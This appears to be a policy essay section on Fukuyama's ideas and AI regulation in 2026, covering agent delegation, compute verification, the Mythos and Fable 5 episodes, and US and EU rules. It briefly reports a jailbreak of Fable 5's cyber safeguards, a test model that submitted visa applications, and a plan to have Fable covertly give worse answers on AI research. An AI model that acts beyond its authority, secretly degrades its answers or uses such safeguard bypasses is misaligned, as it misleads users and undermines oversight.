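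That prediction does not depend on machines being conscious or malicious, which makes it more robust than many warnings about AI. But it does need a reason to think that people will delegate too much, and the ability of AI systems is not enough of one. Fukuyama noted that Toyota's cord depends on trust. Managers know roughly what their workers want and can dismiss those who abuse their authority, but they have much less experience with a new AI system. If they judge it only by its ability, they will probably trust it too soon. This is a reason to withhold authority until there is good evidence about how a system behaves, but not a case against delegation in general. Fukuyama wants American officials to have more discretion, because he thinks detailed rules prevent them from using their judgement.

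In a signed reply, Jerry Kaplan called the essay's claim that AI poses a real existential threat "a wild exaggeration". He argued that AI systems want nothing and cannot go rogue in the usual sense, so the real danger comes from people who misuse them. He also thought agents were "pretty much nowhere yet" and would take 10 to 20 years to mature, leaving plenty of time to test them.

The first objection doesn't answer the delegation argument, because an agent doesn't have to want anything to do something its owner never intended. The timetable already looks too slow, since by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Kaplan is right that losing control of an agent is a long way from the end of humanity. Whether a mistake becomes a catastrophe depends on how much authority people have given the agent and whether they can take it back.

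Another reader, who had campaigned with Fukuyama for changes to social media, asked whom an agent would serve. A company that builds and runs an agent may design it to benefit the company at the user's expense. He proposed independent agents with a legal duty of loyalty to their users, checked by outside auditors. This conflict of interest is missing from Fukuyama's military example, since a lieutenant does not normally answer to a supplier as well as a general.

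### Why he doubts explosive growth

Although Fukuyama feared AI agents, he doubted some of what AI companies promised. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published on 8 October 2025, Fukuyama (2025) disputed forecasts that advanced economies would soon grow by 10, 15 or 20 per cent a year, when 2 to 3 per cent now counts as substantial. He left open whether machines would ever surpass human intelligence. He mentioned the view that language models lack the speculative insight needed for real discovery, which is less convincing now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. His main argument did not rely on that view, because he assumed for the sake of argument that machines would surpass human intelligence.

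He argued that a shortage of intelligence does not hold growth back. People already have more collective brainpower than ever, but growth also requires materials, and he believed that the large economies would soon run out of land, water and energy if they grew by 10 per cent a year. New products also need repeated physical trials, because he thought no machine could fully simulate how objects behave in the world. In his view, Silicon Valley had drawn the wrong lesson from software, since a company can copy a program for millions of users far more easily than it can build millions of cars.

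Fukuyama's best example is drinking water. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that advanced AI would soon be able to supply clean water to cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replied that people already know how to build a good water system, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up, and in some cities armed gangs profit from reselling water. He wrote that an intelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way of overcoming it. He had made a related point to Walker, saying that political intelligence depends on context and that what works in China may not work in India, or may work only in some Indian states.

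The water example is more convincing than the claim about physical trials. Fukuyama credits AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, with solving problems that had seemed beyond earlier technology. In that case, computation replaced much slow laboratory work. The claim about materials also assumes that rapid growth must use resources at roughly today's rate, but an economy can grow by using them more efficiently.

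Even if he is right about growth, the same obstacles offer less protection against harm. A city needs thousands of people to cooperate to build a water system, but someone can attack the existing system without their cooperation. A machine also lacks the power to overcome political resistance only until people give it that power, and he expects them to do so. Slower growth would still affect the case for regulation, because a country would lose less by delaying AI if the benefits were going to arrive gradually anyway.

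### The calls for a regulator and a slowdown

Fukuyama still sounded cautious in *People that live in a democracy need to understand a little bit* (2026), an interview published by Aarhus University. He said the greatest fear was inequality, both between people who gain from AI and those who lose their jobs, and between countries that lead in AI and those without it. He advised people to "wait and observe the effects". He was answering a question about work and democratic institutions, and discussing whether AI would replace service workers or help them, so his advice may not mean he opposes early regulation. Waiting makes more sense in that context than with an agent that might do irreversible damage.

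Also in 2026, Fukuyama published the essay *We Need an AI Regulator*. One reader replied on Persuasion that democracies could become more authoritarian if they adopted licensing, advance approval of models and emergency decisions by the executive, and cited President Trump's intervention against the AI company Anthropic. Another thought that private interests had already captured the government that would do the regulating. Fukuyama's bioethics agency had faced similar objections twenty years earlier. Both dangers can exist in one agency, which might treat companies the president dislikes harshly and his allies leniently. However, calling for an AI regulator does not in itself revive the 2002 agency, since people can want a regulator for many different reasons.

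In September 2026 Fukuyama wrote that he had changed his mind about AI and now favoured regulation and a negotiated slowdown. A negotiated agreement would address the difficulty he had described to Fasting, because a country that slowed down would have less reason to fear that its rivals would race ahead. Each side would still need to know whether the others were complying. Fukuyama had thought such checks possible for nuclear weapons but not for small biology laboratories, so the usefulness of his proposal depends on which of them AI development resembles more.

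A slowdown is compatible with Fukuyama's more modest claim of 2002, so he has changed his judgment of AI but not his view of what governments can do.

### Who else uses the book

Few writers on AI governance draw directly on *Our Posthuman Future*, and the clearest examples come from people interviewing Fukuyama. Walker uses the book most, extending its concern for human nature to machines. He asks what happens to liberal democracy if equal rights depend on a shared essence and some of its members are not human. He also takes up Fukuyama's claim that many Asian traditions distinguish less sharply between people and the rest of nature, and wonders whether Asian countries will be the first to recognise rights for AIs. Fukuyama told him it was possible. These questions concern the status of AI rather than which systems a government should permit.

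The introduction to *My Q&A with Francis Fukuyama on AI and liberal democracy*, published in a newsletter for supporters of economic growth, recalls that in the book Fukuyama called the information revolution "benign" and saw biotechnology as the threat to human nature. It does not argue for the regulatory agency he proposed.

Kanev (2025), a philosopher at Sofia University, discusses Fukuyama's liberalism more generally in *Liberalism in the Age of AI*. Kanev argues that Fukuyama does not fully consider the danger that technology will advance faster than collective wisdom, and that AI could still strengthen liberal democracy. The criticism seems overstated, since Fukuyama had described much the same danger to Fasting in 2023. The debate is also about whether liberalism can survive AI, and a reader could accept either side without accepting the case for regulation in *Our Posthuman Future*.

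None of these writers uses the book's reply to the inevitability thesis or its design for an agency, the two parts most relevant to governing AI. Many people now argue that governments can and should control AI, but they didn't necessarily get the idea from Fukuyama.

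## How well the model fits advanced AI

A regulator of the kind Fukuyama proposed has to see how people use a technology and then separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The first task is easier for AI than for gene editing, at least until a developer publishes a model, but the second is much harder.

### What an outsider can detect

In 2023, Fukuyama's test for a technology was how easily an outsider could monitor it. Nuclear programmes are easy to monitor by this standard, while gene editing is hard. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, looks more like the nuclear case. It takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, which few organisations can afford. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs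 at roughly five, far fewer than Britain's fertility clinics.

A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. The same data centre can be used to train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but there is no routine equivalent for AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff, including whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually verify compliance this way, but some of the technology did not exist yet. In July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools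 for pacing automated AI development, which suggests the tools were still not ready.

Governments also need to know where the chips are. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Huang said he had been unaware of it. Chips are much easier to smuggle than an enrichment plant, although a smuggler would have to move thousands of them to train a frontier model.

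The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer fits once training ends. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. If the developer publishes the weights, or a thief steals them, monitoring the model becomes about as hard as monitoring small biology laboratories.

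A government can plausibly oversee training, but it has little chance of overseeing every use of a published model, so it would have to decide whether to restrict a model before publication. Even training may become harder to oversee, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computing. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A fixed threshold like this will miss later models that can do the same things with less computing.

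### Sorting the uses of a general-purpose model

Permitted-use regulation suits embryo screening because a couple has to tell the clinic what to test for. A general-purpose model has no short list of uses, and its users rarely have to say what they are using it for.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. A bank or hospital can use such a model to find and repair its own weaknesses, while a criminal can use it to break in. Both can begin by asking it to read some code and list the flaws, and the answer is as useful to an intruder as to the owner. A regulator that allowed defence and forbade attack would therefore have to know who was asking and what they meant to do next.

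A regulator could draw a finer line, allowing people to find flaws but not to write programs that exploit them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model's clearest advance was in exploiting flaws, so the distinction would matter. But defenders also write such programs, to prove a flaw is serious or check that a repair works.

Anthropic at first avoided the problem by selecting users instead of judging what each use was for. It gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, so that they could secure their software. This resembles the prescription rule for Ritalin that Fukuyama admired, since access depends on who is asking. In June the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards that screened requests and restricted many about cybersecurity. Users complained that the safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic said that no developer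 could yet make safeguards that were impossible to get around.

Within days the US government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound minor, but if its account is right, the government was worried about a request that any conscientious programmer might make.

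Sorting by use works better when an organisation uses AI for a known purpose. In an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, Alexander Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that policymakers should say what AI ought to be for. He pointed out that many people will encounter it in areas such as finance, health care and employment. Existing regulators know those fields and can judge a tool for screening job applicants without deciding whether the underlying model is safe for other uses.

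The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches. Much like Fukuyama's scheme, it bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models fit none of these categories, so the EU wrote separate duties for the companies that provide them. Providers generally have to document their models. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model normally counts as one of the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

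Rules on uses have also been slow to take effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. Legislators evidently find it easier to forbid one plainly harmful use than to set conditions for many useful ones.

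American states have mostly regulated frontier AI developers directly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that follow industry practice became law.

### Harm before release

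A rule on uses also comes too late for some dangers. A company can train a model, test it and let its own staff use it for months before any customer does. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October 2026 the first case before a new White House task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A rule about what customers may do with a product would not have covered that case. Nor would it stop a thief from copying weights the company never meant to release, or the company from using an unreleased model to design the next one.

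The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also consider risks from development.

Fukuyama wanted his agency to have authority over research, and that authority would fill this gap. With it, an AI regulator could inspect a model in training or restrict its use inside the company. Some American legislators now want parts of that power. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to cover the development and storage of a model as well as its deployment. The SAFE AI Act, which members of both parties published as a discussion draft in December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Hashim and colleagues think the draft would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI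 research.

However, authority over research is harder to justify in AI than in fertility medicine. Embryos are easy for a regulator to recognise, and few laboratories work with them. AI research is mostly ordinary programming, and students and small companies do it too. American law also protects the publication of research as speech. A regulator in charge of all AI research would have to ignore most of it or choose its cases arbitrarily. It would do better to limit itself to very large training runs and the models they produce, which are the easiest part of AI development for inspectors to detect.

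### What premarket approval would require

Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged it acceptable. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, studied what it would take to regulate AI the way the FDA regulates medicines.

The FDA is powerful because it controls access to the market. A company that cannot market a drug to doctors cannot sell it. The institute found no comparable point of control for AI and thought one would be difficult to define. For example, if the market includes every company that develops AI for its own use, Walmart counts as an AI company. A regulator would also need serious penalties, because the largest firms can treat ordinary fines as a cost of business. The FDA can recall drugs, stop imports at the border and permanently bar people from the industry.

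A law creating an AI agency would have to be unusually explicit. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the long-standing rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It had already required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. The institute therefore advised Congress to state that a new AI agency may interpret gaps in its own law. Fukuyama wanted regulators to learn by trial and error where to set limits, and they could now do that safely only if Congress had authorized it.

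Drugs are also easier to test than AI models. Researchers test a drug against a particular disease, and it stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep updating models and users connect them to new tools. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, three specialists write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate does not work for a system that changes after certification.

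The evaluator's speed also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation in which the evaluator could not block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if the evaluator had enough staff and tools to keep up.

### The American actions of 2026

In 2026 the United States acquired something close to premarket approval for AI without passing a law. Earlier that year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Mythos Preview changed the administration's attitude. By early May, reports that the White House planned to vet frontier models before release had led to talk of an "FDA for AI". Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid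 Response* why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to require such vetting.

On 2 June President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

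Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. After private negotiations, the government relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners until the government cleared a wider launch in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describe the result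 as licensing in practice.

The episode is strong evidence for Fukuyama's claim that governments can control technology. The government needed only one letter to make Anthropic withdraw a product that, by the company's account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order, whereas no letter could have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. The order was also crude. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that it cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

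The administration's approach to regulation had little in common with the agency Fukuyama designed. He wanted Congress to create the regulator and settle the largest questions itself. The administration instead relied on export controls, which hardly anyone had expected it to use on a released model.

Fukuyama also wanted decisions to rest on expertise. The government had some, since its testers had worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government has not shown that their findings led to the decision. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency that was supposed to help set up the testing had lost a third of its staff.

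The public took no part. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret, so citizens could not read the rules, let alone deliberate about them as Fukuyama had proposed.

In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, contrasted the government's action against Anthropic's Mythos with the regulation of medicines. When the FDA rejects a drug, it must give written reasons based on grounds listed in its statute, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Anthropic had none of these protections. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, and a government that fears an attack can't always wait for Congress. That is a good argument for temporary emergency powers, but not for keeping the rules secret afterwards.

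### The dispute over independence

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

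Specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations thought a new body to write AI safety standards could work, but they worried about who would fund it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the ratings. The specialists recommended that AI companies not fund the writing of standards, although they could fund shared testing equipment. The new body would also need guaranteed access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time. A government agency would not necessarily avoid the conflict of interest. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work.

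They added that the public would not trust a body that tested only for dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Fukuyama's citizen panels could help here. Ball separates technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is, from questions of fairness that voters can judge. His example of a fairness question is Anthropic's short-lived plan to have Fable give worse answers about frontier AI research without telling the user. A citizen panel could judge whether that was acceptable without running any tests.

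A more basic objection is that any body with the power to hold back a model will misuse that power. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that such a regulator would be captured by industry and would punish companies the president disliked. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because models produce speech. His suspicion is plausible. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, though allies of the administration deny that this was connected to the export controls. Yet Londoño objects to unchecked discretion as much as to regulation. He considers the White House's improvised system worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, and he wants Congress to write a statute.

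Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, argues that an expert regulator insulated from politics is the answer to political misuse. He points to Boeing, which lobbied for looser oversight before two of its planes crashed, killing 346 people. But he also explains why such a regulator would be hard to build. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. A president could therefore dismiss Fukuyama's commissioners for a decision he disliked.

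Congress could restrain an AI regulator through procedure even if the regulator's head had no protection from dismissal. The head of the FDA has none, and the agency's limits come largely from its statute. An AI law could require published reasons, deadlines and appeals to the courts. These requirements would work better against political revenge than against regulatory capture. A company whose model is unfairly refused has a strong reason to sue, but when a regulator approves a dangerous model too easily, the people at risk may not find out until the harm is done.

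Since the autumn the administration has leaned towards self-regulation. In September it signed an accord with AI companies that Trump called "morally binding", and its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began 120 days of work on 15 October. The task force may let the industry set up its own regulatory body, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that fixed rules could have unintended consequences because knowledge about AI keeps changing. Kupor's objection to detailed legislation is reasonable, but Fukuyama wanted an agency so that the rules could change without a new law each time. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

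Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. SAFE comes closest to the agency Fukuyama proposed, because it combines a statute and expert staff with authority over development. None of the bills is law, and most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, about twice the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of the draft.
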